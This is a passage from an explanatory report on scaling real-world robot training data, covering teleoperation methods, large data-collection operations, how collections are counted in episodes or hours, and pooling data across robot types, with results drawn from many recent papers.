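# Scaling real-world robot data: teleoperation, robot fleets and autonomous collection

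## What robot training data is and how it is counted

Robot training data consists of recordings of what a robot sensed, which commands its motors received, and what happened as a result. Developers use these recordings to train a policy, the model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Policies learn from examples, as language models do, so engineers don't have to program each motion. Language model developers could use text that was already online, but no comparable store of robot actions existed, so roboticists have had to make their own examples. Each hour of recording takes an hour of a person's or a machine's time.

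The basic unit is the episode, one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. Researchers also call it a trajectory or, when a person provides it, a demonstration.

### One attempt at folding a towel

*Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,718 episodes, 350 of which show two low-cost robot arms trying to fold a tea towel, sometimes unsuccessfully. Three cameras filmed each attempt at 20 frames a second. For each time step, the files contain 12 measured positions and 12 commanded positions for the joints and grippers of both arms. The full collection lasts about 26 hours, so the average episode is about 25 seconds long. A towel episode of that length contains 500 time steps, 1,500 images and 12,000 position values.

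The recorded commands come from the person or policy controlling the robot. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a common form of teleoperation in which the operator moves a pair of "leader" arms by hand. A computer reads the leader arms' joint positions 200 times a second and sends the latest ones to the robot, which copies them. The same positions are saved 60 times a second as the recorded commands. *XRoboToolkit* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a headset and hand controllers, with software that calculates the joint angles needed for the gripper to follow the operator's hand. When a trained policy controls the robot, the policy's outputs are recorded as the commands.

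Commands and measured positions need separate entries because the two often differ. A gripper closing on a thick fold of cloth stops before it reaches the commanded width, and the difference is a sign of contact. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026), a full record would also include the goal, the recording conditions, the time between steps, events such as a person taking over, and the outcome. Timing matters because if a file pairs an image with a command sent before the camera took the picture, the policy learns to react to the wrong moment.

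The instruction is usually a short sentence, such as "fold the towel". *MiraBench* (2026) describes a small simulated dataset in the widely used LeRobot file format. Each frame in the dataset contains the desired and measured joint positions, a timestamp and a number that identifies the instruction in a separate list.

The success label comes last. Selvaraj and colleagues relied on their operator's judgement alone to label each attempt successful if the robot reached the goal cleanly, suboptimal if it got there with a poor finish, and a failure otherwise. People demonstrated 50 of the towel episodes. Trained policies performed the other 300 on their own, with 69 successes, 39 suboptimal folds and 192 failures.

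### How a policy learns from the record

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the model receives the camera views and the robot's state at some point in a demonstration and predicts the next action. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between that prediction and what the operator did. It does this by lowering −log π(a | o, ℓ) across all the examples, where o is what the robot sensed, ℓ is the instruction, a is the recorded action, and π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the policy gives to that action.

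Each time step can serve as a training example, so one 25-second fold yields about 500 examples, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* by Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), the policy takes in three images and 14 joint values and predicts the next 30 sets of joint targets, which cover one second of motion at the speed they run it.

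A policy trained by cloning can at best match its demonstrators, and its errors compound. Once a corner of the towel slips, the robot faces a heap of cloth that may look like nothing in the demonstrations, so its next move is likely to be worse. Failed attempts contain information about these situations, but plain cloning cannot use them because it would teach the robot to repeat the failure.

Reinforcement learning can turn one success label per episode into a score for every moment in it. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one way to do this. An attempt loses one point per time step, plus a large fixed penalty if it fails. The researchers train a second model, the value function, to predict from the scene how many more points the attempt will lose. For an attempt that is going well, this amounts to predicting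 how many steps remain.

The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse things went than the value function predicted. Suppose it predicts 400 more steps at one moment and, 50 steps later, only 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If the robot drops the towel and the prediction jumps to 600, the advantage is strongly negative. The team then trains the policy on all the episodes, including failures, with an extra line of text in the input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is deployed, that line is always set to positive. The policy can therefore learn from both the good first half of a failed fold and the mistake that followed, because each is labeled.

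On some of the hardest tasks, including folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method depends on careful records. Selvaraj and colleagues warn that they cut their successful episodes at completion but let failures run until the operator stopped them. A model trained on those files to recognise failure could simply learn that failures are long and end with an idle robot.

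Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually start from a model that already handles pictures and text. Amin and colleagues, for example, started from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and added a part with 860 million parameters that generates movement. Developers then pretrain the policy on varied data from many tasks and often many robots, and post-training narrows it to a particular robot or job.

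In *YUBI*, Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues (2026) measured what the first stage contributes. They further pretrained an existing VLA on 8,434 hours of recordings of people using handheld grippers. This alone barely helped with the tasks they tested. But after post-training on a parts-sorting task, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 without the extra pretraining. On an easier task with socks, the scores were 19 and 16, too close to tell apart with so few attempts.

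### Why the internet had text but no robot actions

Text can be used as training data almost unchanged, because a model learns by predicting the next word in a passage and the passage already contains the answer. According to Potter, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), while the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg put the shortfall in robot data relative to text at 100,000 years.

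Behaviour cloning needs a record of actions, which the internet's many videos of people folding towels lack. The videos show the cloth moving, but not the joint angles, grip force or command that produced the motion, and a human hand has different joints from a gripper. A survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), also titled *Physical AI*, lists frames and timestamps as all that human video directly records, with actions "usually inferred". Video of a robot has much the same gap unless somebody also saved the motor log.

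Software can fill in part of what is missing. In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the movement of the wearer's camera and the pose of the hands in each frame, then combine the two to trace the hands' path through the room. The result is an estimate of human motion, which someone still has to map onto a particular robot, and the video doesn't show whether that robot could carry it out.

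### Episodes, hours and other units

Developers describe their collections by the number of episodes, hours, tasks, scenes (settings) and embodiments (robot bodies). None of these units converts reliably into another.

Episodes vary most visibly in length. Gao and colleagues describe the QT-Opt project, in which seven robot arms practised picking objects out of bins and each attempt took about five seconds. The two-armed, multi-stage tasks in *FineART* (2026) average two and a half minutes. *AtomEgo* (2026) gives the number of episodes and hours it used from several public datasets, and the average episode lengths fall between those two figures.

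| Collection | Episodes | Hours | Average episode | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | 580,000 | 800 | 5 seconds | Gao and colleagues |
| RoboMIND (part) | 83,152 | 222 | 10 seconds | *AtomEgo* |
| DROID (part) | 64,124 | 343 | 19 seconds | *AtomEgo* |
| AgiBot World Beta (part) | 21,837 | 314 | 52 seconds | *AtomEgo* |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 | 3,553 | 95 seconds | Allshire and colleagues |
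| FineART | 40,543 | 1,718 | 153 seconds | *FineART* |

QT-Opt has 14 times as many episodes as FineART but fewer than half as many hours. The choice of unit can also change how large a share of a mixture each source appears to have. In *AtomEgo*, first-person human video makes up 19 percent of the training data by episodes and 41 percent by hours. In *HandUMI* (2026), 101 recordings of towel folding totaled only 19 minutes, and a policy trained on them failed all 20 of its attempts. With 562 recordings, the policy succeeded in 12 of 20, but the later sessions also used new calibrations, so the additional data may not explain the whole gain.

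A single collection can have several totals. Ohkawa and colleagues report 5.56 million episodes and 25.5 million "demos", a figure that counts every pairing of video, language and action. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) notes that the ABC-130K dataset card lists 130,703 episodes and 3,591 hours, which is fewer episodes but more hours than the dataset's paper gives.

Task and scene counts are rough measures of variety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory points out that "tidy the desk" can test quite different abilities depending on the objects and their arrangement, so a long list of task names is weak evidence of variety. Scene counts are more informative. DROID has 76,000 episodes from 564 scenes, while BridgeData V2, another well-known dataset, has 60,096 from 24 environments. Counting embodiments raises a separate problem, since the same numerical command can move two robots differently.

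Hours look like the safest unit, but the total depends heavily on whether they are counted before or after filtering. Wu and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours from 20 kinds of robot and kept 50,000. Their filters removed episodes with jerky signals and episodes in which almost nothing moved for more than 95 percent of the time. Human annotators compared the recorded joint positions with the video and discarded recordings where the two did not match, along with blurred or obstructed footage. They also kept about half of roughly 20,000 hours of human video. *AtomEgo* kept a much larger share, 2,659 of 3,033 hours, so there is no standard rate for converting raw hours into usable ones. Strict filters can also remove useful data, because a sudden spike in force may be a sensor fault or the moment of contact that a robot needs to learn about.

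Totals also differ in whether they count hours of robots, people or simulation. Wu and colleagues advertise 60,000 hours, made up of 50,000 hours of robots and 10,000 of people. None of the 54,560 hours from Ohkawa and colleagues includes a robot. People move faster than robots can safely follow, and Ohkawa and colleagues had to lower the control rate when robots ran the learned policy. An hour of a person therefore probably contains more action than an hour of a robot but needs more work before a robot can use it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports 10,208 hours of "robot trajectories", some of which it says come from simulators. It counts simultaneous camera views once, while others count each view. Ego-Exo4D, a dataset of people filmed from several angles, has 1,286 hours of video, but only 221 hours come from the first-person cameras.

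Some writers count data in years of continuous recording, each equal to 8,760 hours. By that measure, ABC-130K holds about five months of data. The recordings of Ohkawa and colleagues total a little over six years, and 363 people working at 44 desks produced them in six months.

Developers gather robot training data in five main ways. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly, which records exact commands for the robot that will later do the work. Laboratories also pool recordings from many types of robot, so that one policy can train on more data than any single laboratory could collect. In autonomous collection, a robot practises under its own policy with little human control and records its attempts, including failures. Fleet learning uses data from robots already at work to improve a policy they all share. People can also collect data without a robot by recording themselves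 with handheld grippers or head-mounted cameras.

Supporters of these methods disagree about how much data a capable robot needs and how fast collection can grow, given that recording takes real time, machines and people. A more recent dispute is whether AI systems that run their own research would face the same limit or learn to manage with far less data.

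## The case for people driving robots by remote control

Teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot, directly addresses the shortage of robot data. Supporters argue that only data from the robot itself shows exactly what that robot can do. When a teleoperated robot folds a towel, for example, the recording shows that its gripper can reach the corner, so developers don't have to estimate this. Supporters also think the data is worth the labour and machine time, and that developers who need more of it for a policy should buy more robots and hire more operators.

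### The argument against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued for real robot data in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). A spork combines a spoon with a fork and does neither job well. Levine uses the word for data that substitutes for a robot's own experience, such as simulations, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers.

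A designer who uses a substitute has to decide how it corresponds to the robot, for instance which position of a human hand matches which position of a gripper. The policy learns something useful only where that correspondence holds. As models become more capable, they get better at distinguishing the substitute from the robot, so they can learn one behavior for the simulator and another for the robot, and less carries over between the two. The designer can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes details the model could have used.

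Levine accepts substitutes for robot data as a supplement, provided the robot data comes first. He gave two analogies in an interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine* (2026). Pilots learn from a flight simulator because they already know the physical world and understand what the simulator represents. Someone who has salted food before can follow a cooking video without working out the cook's muscle movements. Levine thinks a robot model needs a similar foundation of physical experience before it can make good use of other sources.

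His evidence is an experiment by his colleague Suraj Nair and a collaborator at Georgia Tech. They took models trained on robot data, added human video, and examined how the models represented each kind of recording internally. In a small model with little robot data, human and robot recordings fell into separate groups. With a lot of data from many robots, the recordings grouped by task, whether a human or a robot performed it. The result is suggestive, but Levine's claim is about the order in which the data is added, and he does not mention a comparison model that started with human video and added robot data afterwards.

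In *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, McCormick and Beard (2026) compare learning from video to learning golf by watching it. They say practising with any body would help more, and practising with one's own would help most. They estimate that a developer whose data comes from mismatched hardware needs 100 or 1,000 times as much of it. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and Beard has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs Standard Bots, which sells robots and the tools to train them. Projects such as Open X-Embodiment take the opposite approach and pool data from many kinds of robot.

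The case for remote control is easier to defend when it is limited to robots that have to drive, lift and reach at the same time. These robots need data from their whole bodies, and Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIRoA MoMa* that handheld grippers record only what a hand does.

One reader commenting on Levine's essay called its argument close to a tautology, because the real thing is obviously the best thing to train on. The useful question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player, by analogy, can build most of the necessary skill through drills before facing strong opponents. Another reader pointed out that a two-fingered gripper differs from a robot hand more than a human hand does, so recordings of people might be a closer match for a humanoid with fingers than data from robots with grippers. This seems right for such robots, and it limits how much of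 the existing teleoperated data will suit them. A third reader asked whether teleoperated data is the real thing, since a policy trained on it learns to act like a person working a remote control. Experiments described below suggest that this worry is justified.

### How an operator controls the robot

The cheapest controller is a phone. RoboTurk (Mandlekar and colleagues, 2018) let people control simulated arms with a smartphone while a distant server did the computing. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system of this kind. The phone's augmented-reality software tracks its position and tilt, and an app sends any change to a server 20 times a second. The server moves the gripper's target to match and streams video to the operator's web browser, so the operator can correct the arm's movement. When the app controls a real robot, it cuts the connection if the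 phone moves too fast, because somebody may have dropped it.

Sending only changes in position lets operators who run out of room disengage, bring their hand back to a comfortable place and carry on. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) calls this relative mapping and notes that each disengagement puts a pause in the recording. With absolute mapping, a given hand position always corresponds to the same robot position. The motion is more continuous, but the operator's reach limits the robot's.

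Leader arms avoid part of this translation because the robot copies their joint angles directly. ALOHA, a well-known two-armed system, costs about $20,000 including its robot arms. GELLO cut the price of a leader device to about $300, not including a robot.

Joint-by-joint control can matter for robots such as the Toyota Human Support Robot, which Takanami and colleagues used. This wheeled robot's arm has only four joints, so it often has to use its lift and base to put the gripper at the right angle. A gamepad would move one axis at a time, and with a headset's hand controllers, software would have to determine how to divide each movement among the arm, lift and base. The team chose a leader device with a joint for each of these parts, so the robot mirrors the operator's posture. The operator uses a small game controller for the gripper, the head and driving.

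Headsets let the operator look around by turning their head, which helps when the robot has to move or search for something, but they are tiring to use. In the Maniformer team's tests, operators reported discomfort after an average of 19 minutes in a headset, compared with 62 minutes at a flat screen. The gap is large, although the team ran only nine sessions per device and excluded a few outliers.

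For short tasks, the choice of device seems to matter less. Agarwal and colleagues had 12 people each perform simulated tasks with two devices. Average completion times were 26 seconds with a headset, 30 with a phone, 31 with a 3D mouse (a desktop knob that moves in every direction) and 46 with a keyboard. Times varied so much between attempts that it is hard to tell whether the headset was faster than the phone. The phone had the lowest restart rate, at 29 percent, compared with 42 percent for the headset.

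### From RoboTurk to data factories

In 2019 the RoboTurk team moved from simulation to real arms, and 54 people recorded 111 hours of data in a week. Google's RT-1 project, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues described in 2022, used 13 robots to collect about 130,000 episodes over 17 months. For DROID, published in 2024, 50 people on three continents collected 350 hours of data in a year, using the same design of single-armed robot in hundreds of scenes.

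Companies then began to spend far more on collecting data. According to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year to train π0, its first general-purpose model. In 2025 AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, released AgiBot World, which has 2,976 hours of data from a fleet of about 100 robots. AgiBot built settings for its robots in a single facility, whereas DROID's organisers had sent a standard robot to many places.

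Data collection projects in 2026 differ widely in who operates the robots and where. Allshire and colleagues collected the open ABC-130K dataset on two-armed stations that cost $8,000 each, while AgiBot World's robots cost $30,000. The tasks include folding paper planes and pulling credit cards out of wallets.

Allshire and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that additional hours are worth paying for. They trained policies on four delicate tasks, such as capping a pen and sorting LEGO bricks, with no pretraining, pretraining on the public dataset, or pretraining on an internal collection of 7,000 hours. On every task, the policy with more pretraining data did better. The comparison covers only three amounts of pretraining data per task, so it gives little indication of when the gains might stop.

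In Japan, Takanami and colleagues use 56 identical Toyota robots at eight sites. Operators drive them over a private network from remote centres, so the organisation can hire people who live far from any robot. Operators must first pass a proficiency course. Software then assigns each of them a task made up of fixed steps, such as driving to a shelf and grasping a bottle, and records whether each step succeeded. Managers track operators' performance on dashboards. The robots store video on their own drives because streaming it over wireless links lost frames, and staff can swap a full drive without stopping the session.

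This system has recorded 80,809 hours of data. The team further trained an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model on part of that data and fine-tuned it for five tasks. The resulting policies succeeded in 60 of 70 trials. Each trial covered one step from a prepared starting position, which is easier than completing a whole task, where one failed step can cause later steps to fail.

For COBALT, more than 50 inexperienced people in nine countries used their phones to control simulated robots, producing most of a 50-hour dataset in five days. Agarwal and colleagues filtered out the demonstrations with the longest, most roundabout paths before training. Their best policies lifted an object every time but completed a longer kitchen task in only 12 percent of attempts. They also tested the phone interface on a real arm, where a policy trained on 98 expert demonstrations lifted the object in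 13 of 25 attempts. The project shows that organisers can recruit and train novices quickly, but not that strangers can safely drive expensive machines over the internet.

Other groups are using mobile robots to collect open datasets. HIW-500, from BitRobot and the AI company Hugging Face, contains more than 500 hours of data, according to Takanami and colleagues.

The largest of these operations appears to be Chinese. The Maniformer team, whose project page AgiBot hosts, reports more than 200,000 collection hours across more than 20,000 tasks. At this scale, collection resembles factory work. The team logged six operators who worked continuously at flat screens for five to seven weeks. They began at roughly 180 to 400 successful items per effective hour and finished at 790 to 1,030, or about one every four seconds. The team attributes the improvement partly to coordination, since beginners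 move one part of the robot at a time while experienced operators overlap the movements.

### How the controls shape the data

The Maniformer team used its experience to study how the equipment affects what operators record, which dataset papers rarely measure. The team's central claim is that a successful demonstration can still be a bad example to learn from.

One experiment compared three ways of controlling a mobile robot. In the first, the operator used hand controllers for everything and switched between modes to drive, bend or reach. In the second, software worked out the waist movement. In the third, the operator's headset also steered the base and head, which left the hands free for the arms and grippers. The team ran each arrangement 30 times on two tasks. The median time to pick an object off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot fell from 35.7 seconds to 26.7 and then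 16.7. The median time to wipe two areas of a table fell from 27.0 seconds to 19.3 and then 15.3. Overall, moving parts in parallel cut the median times by 53 and 43 percent.

Delay slows operators too. The team expresses the total delay as

T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max T_i + T_video

where the terms are the time to send a command, the time to process it, the response time of the slowest body part the task needs, and the time for video to return. Because the slowest part sets the pace, a faster arm doesn't help much if the gripper lags behind. Software that smooths the operator's movements can also add more than 200 milliseconds of lag while taking almost no computing time, so engineers who measure only computing time will miss it.

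In a simulated test, operators needed about 13 seconds to reach a 2-centimetre target. An extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled that to 26 seconds, and an extra 800 milliseconds raised it to 62. Operators overshot the target, waited for the picture to catch up, and reversed. Below about 100 milliseconds, reducing the delay further made little difference. Remote centres have to work within this limit because their networks add delay.

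Contact causes a different problem, because a robot under ordinary position control pushes towards the commanded position whatever stands in its way. A door handle follows an arc around its hinge, and an operator's hand won't trace that arc exactly, so the robot strains against the door. Force control, also called compliant control, lets the arm give way. An experienced operator tried both modes, with 30 attempts at each task. Force control succeeded every time. Position control matched it at stacking blocks but succeeded in only 83 percent of attempts at opening a door, 80 percent at wiping a whiteboard and 87 percent at carrying a box with both hands. In sample recordings, the peak force on the door was 120.5 newtons under position control and 34.6 under force control.

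The team then sorted its 207,030 catalogued hours by task. Tasks that clearly need force control made up 18.5 percent of the time, and tasks that would benefit from it made up another 38.7 percent.

Three further experiments looked at what policies learn from flawed recordings. All of them fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

In one experiment, the operator placed a block outside the robot's view and had the robot pick it up with the nearer hand. When the operator could see the block directly, nothing in the recordings showed why one hand was chosen over the other, and the trained policy picked the correct hand half the time, no better than chance. Restricting the operator to the robot's cameras didn't help if the operator already knew where the block was. When the operator first made the robot lean over and look, the trained policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. It completed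 only 60 percent of the pickups, compared with 33 and 40 percent for the other two policies. More demonstrations of the first two kinds would not have helped, because none of them showed the reason for the choice.

Another experiment tested the effect of calibration errors. Each joint has a sensor that reports its angle, but the zero position can differ by a few degrees between robots, so the same reading can correspond to different poses. The team added errors of this kind to the recorded joint angles and trained policies on four mixtures of 100 demonstrations. The robot had to pass a test tube from one hand to the other and insert it into a rack.

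| Demonstrations used for training | Success in the precise part of the task |
|---|---|
| All correctly calibrated | 63 percent |
| A quarter correct, the rest with errors | 67 percent |
| All with errors, mostly in one direction | 27 percent |
| All with errors that averaged out to zero | 20 percent |

Thirty trials per mixture are too few to separate the top two results. Old data from badly calibrated robots is apparently still usable if some of the data matches the robot that will run the policy. It is not enough for the calibration errors in the data to cancel out on average. When the robot running the policy was out of calibration, all 30 trials failed. Takanami and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Japan, where sensor offsets made policies drift slowly until the team corrected each robot.

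The last experiment tested whether robots learn their operators' wasted movements. The team trained four policies on sets of 100 demonstrations in which 0, 20, 50 or 80 percent contained pauses and detours. The flawed demonstrations had wrist paths about a third longer than the clean ones. Raising the share of flawed demonstrations from 0 to 80 percent lengthened the average demonstrated path by 21.5 centimetres and the policy's path by 19.4 centimetres, or about 90 percent as much. The policy reproduced only 45 percent of the added jerkiness, so the robot's movements looked smoother than the operator's. The time to finish rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds.

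This supports doubts about the quality of teleoperated data. The recording shows what the robot can do, but it also includes whatever the operator did to cope with lag, awkward controls or a badly placed joint. A robot using a policy trained on it may repeat those movements for as long as it uses that policy.

The 200,000 hours show how often certain tasks occur, but the learning experiments used only about 100 demonstrations per policy, a few tasks, one model and sometimes a single training run. The team also added the calibration errors artificially. The direction of the results is believable, but the exact percentages could easily change on another robot.

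### What an hour is worth

These findings make totals in hours harder to interpret. Recording 1,000 successful floor pickups would take almost 10 hours with the Maniformer team's slowest controls and under 5 with its fastest. If both sets of recordings went into a dataset, the slowest controls would account for about twice as many hours for the same number of pickups. Detours and pauses also inflate the total. The operators in the team's logs had 2 to 4.5 times as many successes per hour after several weeks of practice, so new and experienced operators can record the same number of hours but very different amounts of useful action.

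An hour of an expert's demonstrations doesn't necessarily teach a policy four times as much. Maniformer leaves for future work a comparison of policies trained on data from different systems at the same collection budget. Slow demonstrations may also contain useful variety, and some slow movements, such as leaning over to look, are necessary.

Selection changes the totals even more. Takanami and colleagues recorded 80,809 hours, of which about 38,000 came from the 75 tasks they chose to use. After quality checks, their training set held 15,952 hours, about a fifth of the original total. Their public dataset, which includes some later recordings, has 5,025 hours, equal to about a sixteenth of the original total.

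Levine also argues for variety in his interview with The Peterman Post. A car factory's welding robot might make a million welds a month, but training on them would mostly produce a robot that welds cars. He thinks of data as closer to an education programme than to a commodity like oil. Supporters of teleoperation can cite this view, since an operator can set a robot a new task every hour. But hiring more people to repeat the same tasks is a poor way to follow his advice.

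### Cost, speed and touch

The usual objection to teleoperation is its cost. Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that researchers often balk at collecting real-world data, but that it is easier than they assume. Much of his argument relies on robots eventually gathering data while doing useful work, which is different from paying operators to produce demonstrations. Falling equipment prices address the objection more directly. Many laboratories can afford an $8,000 station, but a cheaper robot still needs a person to drive it, and only very rich companies or governments could afford a fleet of a thousand robots.

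Allshire and colleagues found that consistent data is also more expensive to collect. Their operators performed the same task in different ways, which made the data difficult to learn from. For folding cardboard boxes, they collected another 10 hours under a stricter procedure, but the resulting policy still reached only 24 percent. They judged that doing this for every delicate task would be too expensive. They made more progress by running the policy and recording an operator's corrections when it performed poorly.

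Teleoperation is also slow compared with doing the job by hand. *Tool-as-Interface* (2025) trained robots from videos of people using tools to hammer nails, scoop meatballs and flip food in a pan. Collecting the videos took 77 percent less time than teleoperating with a 3D mouse or GELLO leader arms, and the resulting policies had a 71 percent higher success rate. Judging by the Maniformer results, better controls and practised operators would close some of this gap, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same tasks with equally well-designed equipment. Teleoperation probably compares worst on fast, forceful tool use. A video of a person offers much less guidance for a job that requires a robot to coordinate its wheels, lift and arm.

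The objection about touch is harder to answer. A person holding a cup can feel it begin to slip, but phones and ordinary headset controllers don't transmit that sensation. Operators therefore have to judge contact by eye, often through a camera that the gripper partly blocks.

The robot can record forces even if the operator can't feel them. The Toyota robots have a force sensor in the wrist, and the dataset from Takanami and colleagues includes its readings at 100 per second, so a policy can learn from contact that the cameras missed. Force control also makes the operator's errors less damaging. For delicate work, the Maniformer team recommends exoskeletons that push back against the operator, but warns that they are heavy and difficult to calibrate.

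These measures work best for arms with simple grippers. Many tools twist when they meet resistance, and two flat fingers hold them poorly, so robots will need hands with several fingers to use them well. Teleoperation still has no good way to control such hands for this work. Human and robot hands have different joints and move differently, so the operator's fingers don't exactly match the robot's, and a force reading at the wrist can't replace what a person feels through the fingertips.

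## The case for pooling data from many kinds of robot

Supporters of pooling argue that no laboratory can collect enough data alone, because each hour of recording ties up a robot. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open X-Embodiment* that each laboratory's dataset is too narrow to train a general policy, since it may cover only one environment or a few tasks, but that all the datasets together cover far more. They converted 60 existing datasets into a collection of more than a million episodes, over seven times as many as Google had recorded for RT-1.

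Pooling data only helps if experience on one robot body is useful to another. Folding a towel means finding the corners, choosing an order of folds and detecting when a fold has gone wrong. These steps are much the same for any arm, but the joint movements differ. Cross-embodiment training means training one policy on data from several bodies. It produces positive transfer when the added data improves the policy and negative transfer when the added data makes it worse.

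### Making unlike recordings trainable together

The easiest step is a common file format. Open X-Embodiment uses one that allows for different numbers of cameras and kinds of action, so a training program can read every file. But the survey *Physical AI* points out that standardised data cannot by itself resolve the differences between robot bodies.

Pooling the actions takes more work. O'Neill and colleagues reduced every robot's actions to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. They scaled each dataset's values to a common range. But they did not align the coordinate frames, and a number could represent a position in one dataset and a speed in another, so the same seven numbers could move two robots very differently.

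A newer approach pads every robot's actions to the same length. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one long list of numbers with separate slots for gripper poses, arm joints, fingers and other parts. Each robot fills the slots it has, and a mask excludes the rest from training.

Even when two robots' action slots match, the same command can move them different distances. Arms often stop short of the commanded position, so the command has to exceed the intended movement. Suppose that to move its gripper 10 millimetres to the right in one time step, a UR5 (an industrial arm) needs a command of 12 millimetres and a Franka (a research arm) needs 16. If the Franka receives the UR5's command, it moves only 7.5 millimetres. After 20 steps it has covered 150 of the intended 200 millimetres, and its gripper closes short of the object.

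Those figures are invented, but Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, measured the effect. They trained a policy on a UR5's commands and ran it on a Franka, which had to sweep a cloth across a table. It reached too short and never succeeded in 50 attempts. They then trained on the gripper's measured movement, which in the example is 10 millimetres for both arms, and converted it for each robot with a simple formula:

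command = W × movement + b

In the example, b is zero and W is 1.2 for the UR5 and 1.6 for the Franka. The team estimated the real values from less than a minute of random motion. The new policy succeeded in 92 percent of attempts without any training data from a Franka. The problem also arises between two robots of the same model. A policy trained on one Franka's commands moved a box in 98 percent of attempts on that robot and 18 percent on another Franka. With measured movements instead of commands, the success rate on the second robot was 84 percent.

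Camera placement also differs between robots. O'Neill and colleagues used one resized view from each dataset, so the camera position still varied from robot to robot. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) instead describes each movement relative to the camera that sees it. In simulated tests, mixing datasets with their original actions gave worse results than no pretraining on other robots. Naming the robot in the instruction helped, but the policy still did worse than one trained from scratch. Describing actions in the camera's frame gave better results.

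Naming the robot is one form of conditioning on the embodiment, which means telling the policy about the body it controls. Some developers use a learned code for each robot, and others give each dataset its own output layer. The results above suggest that such labels cannot make up for badly aligned actions.

Developers also have to decide how often to sample each dataset during training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only every seventh frame of AgiBot's large gripper dataset but every frame of most smaller ones. Teams that care about one robot often draw half of each training batch from its data, however little there is.

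### RoboNet and Open X-Embodiment

*RoboNet* by Dasari, Ebert and colleagues (2019) was an early test of pooling, with about 162,000 episodes from seven types of robot at four institutions. The team recorded about 104,000 of them and took the rest from public datasets. Any laboratory could add more if they passed a quality check. The robots mostly moved at random, with no operator. A model trained on these recordings learned to predict the video that would follow a movement, and a robot could then use its predictions to choose the movement that seemed likely to bring an object closest to its target.

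The researchers pretrained the model on pooled data that excluded one type of arm, then trained it on a few hundred episodes from that arm. With 400 episodes from a Kuka arm, it succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. Without pretraining, the success rate was 10 percent with the same 400 episodes and 30 percent with 1,800 Kuka episodes. For a Franka arm, pretraining plus 400 episodes also gave 40 percent, compared with 35 percent for 8,000 Franka episodes without pretraining.

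On a third robot, a Baxter, pretraining on the pooled data raised success from 33 to 58 percent, but pretraining only on data from the Sawyer, a similar-looking arm, raised it to 83 percent. Dasari and colleagues suspected that their models were too small to fit such varied data.

Open X-Embodiment was much larger, with datasets from 34 laboratories covering 22 embodiments. However, the paper's two models trained on data from only nine robot arms. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters and the same design as Google's RT-1. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters and started from a model trained on images and text from the web.

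The clearest gains went to laboratories with little data. On four of five small datasets, RT-1-X beat the policy that the dataset's creators had built for their own robot. Its average success rate was 50 percent higher than that of either the creators' policies or RT-1 trained on each dataset separately. Because RT-1 and RT-1-X share a design, the pooled data probably explains the gain over RT-1.

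The gain failed to appear where a robot already had a lot of data:

| Test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40 percent | 27 percent | 50 percent |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30 percent | 27 percent | 30 percent |
| Google's robot | 92 percent | 73 percent | 91 percent |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the weak RT-1-X scores to the model's small size and conclude that a large enough model can benefit from pooled data even where data is plentiful. The table only weakly supports this conclusion, since RT-2-X was clearly ahead in one of three tests and is more than a thousand times larger than RT-1.

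A fairer comparison used two models with 55 billion parameters each: RT-2, trained on data from Google's robot, and RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data. Google's robot attempted tasks that appeared in the WidowX recordings but not in its own. It succeeded in 27 percent of them with RT-2 and 76 percent with RT-2-X. When the researchers removed the WidowX recordings from the pool, the score fell to 43 percent, which is good evidence that the skills came from the WidowX arm. Pooling made almost no difference to how well the robot coped with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, with scores of 62 percent for RT-2 and 61 percent for RT-2-X.

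### Folding shirts on a different arm

RT-2-X learned short tasks such as moving an object to a new place. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harder skill could transfer from one type of robot to another. Physical Intelligence trained the model on data from its own robots, public robot datasets, videos of people and data from the web.

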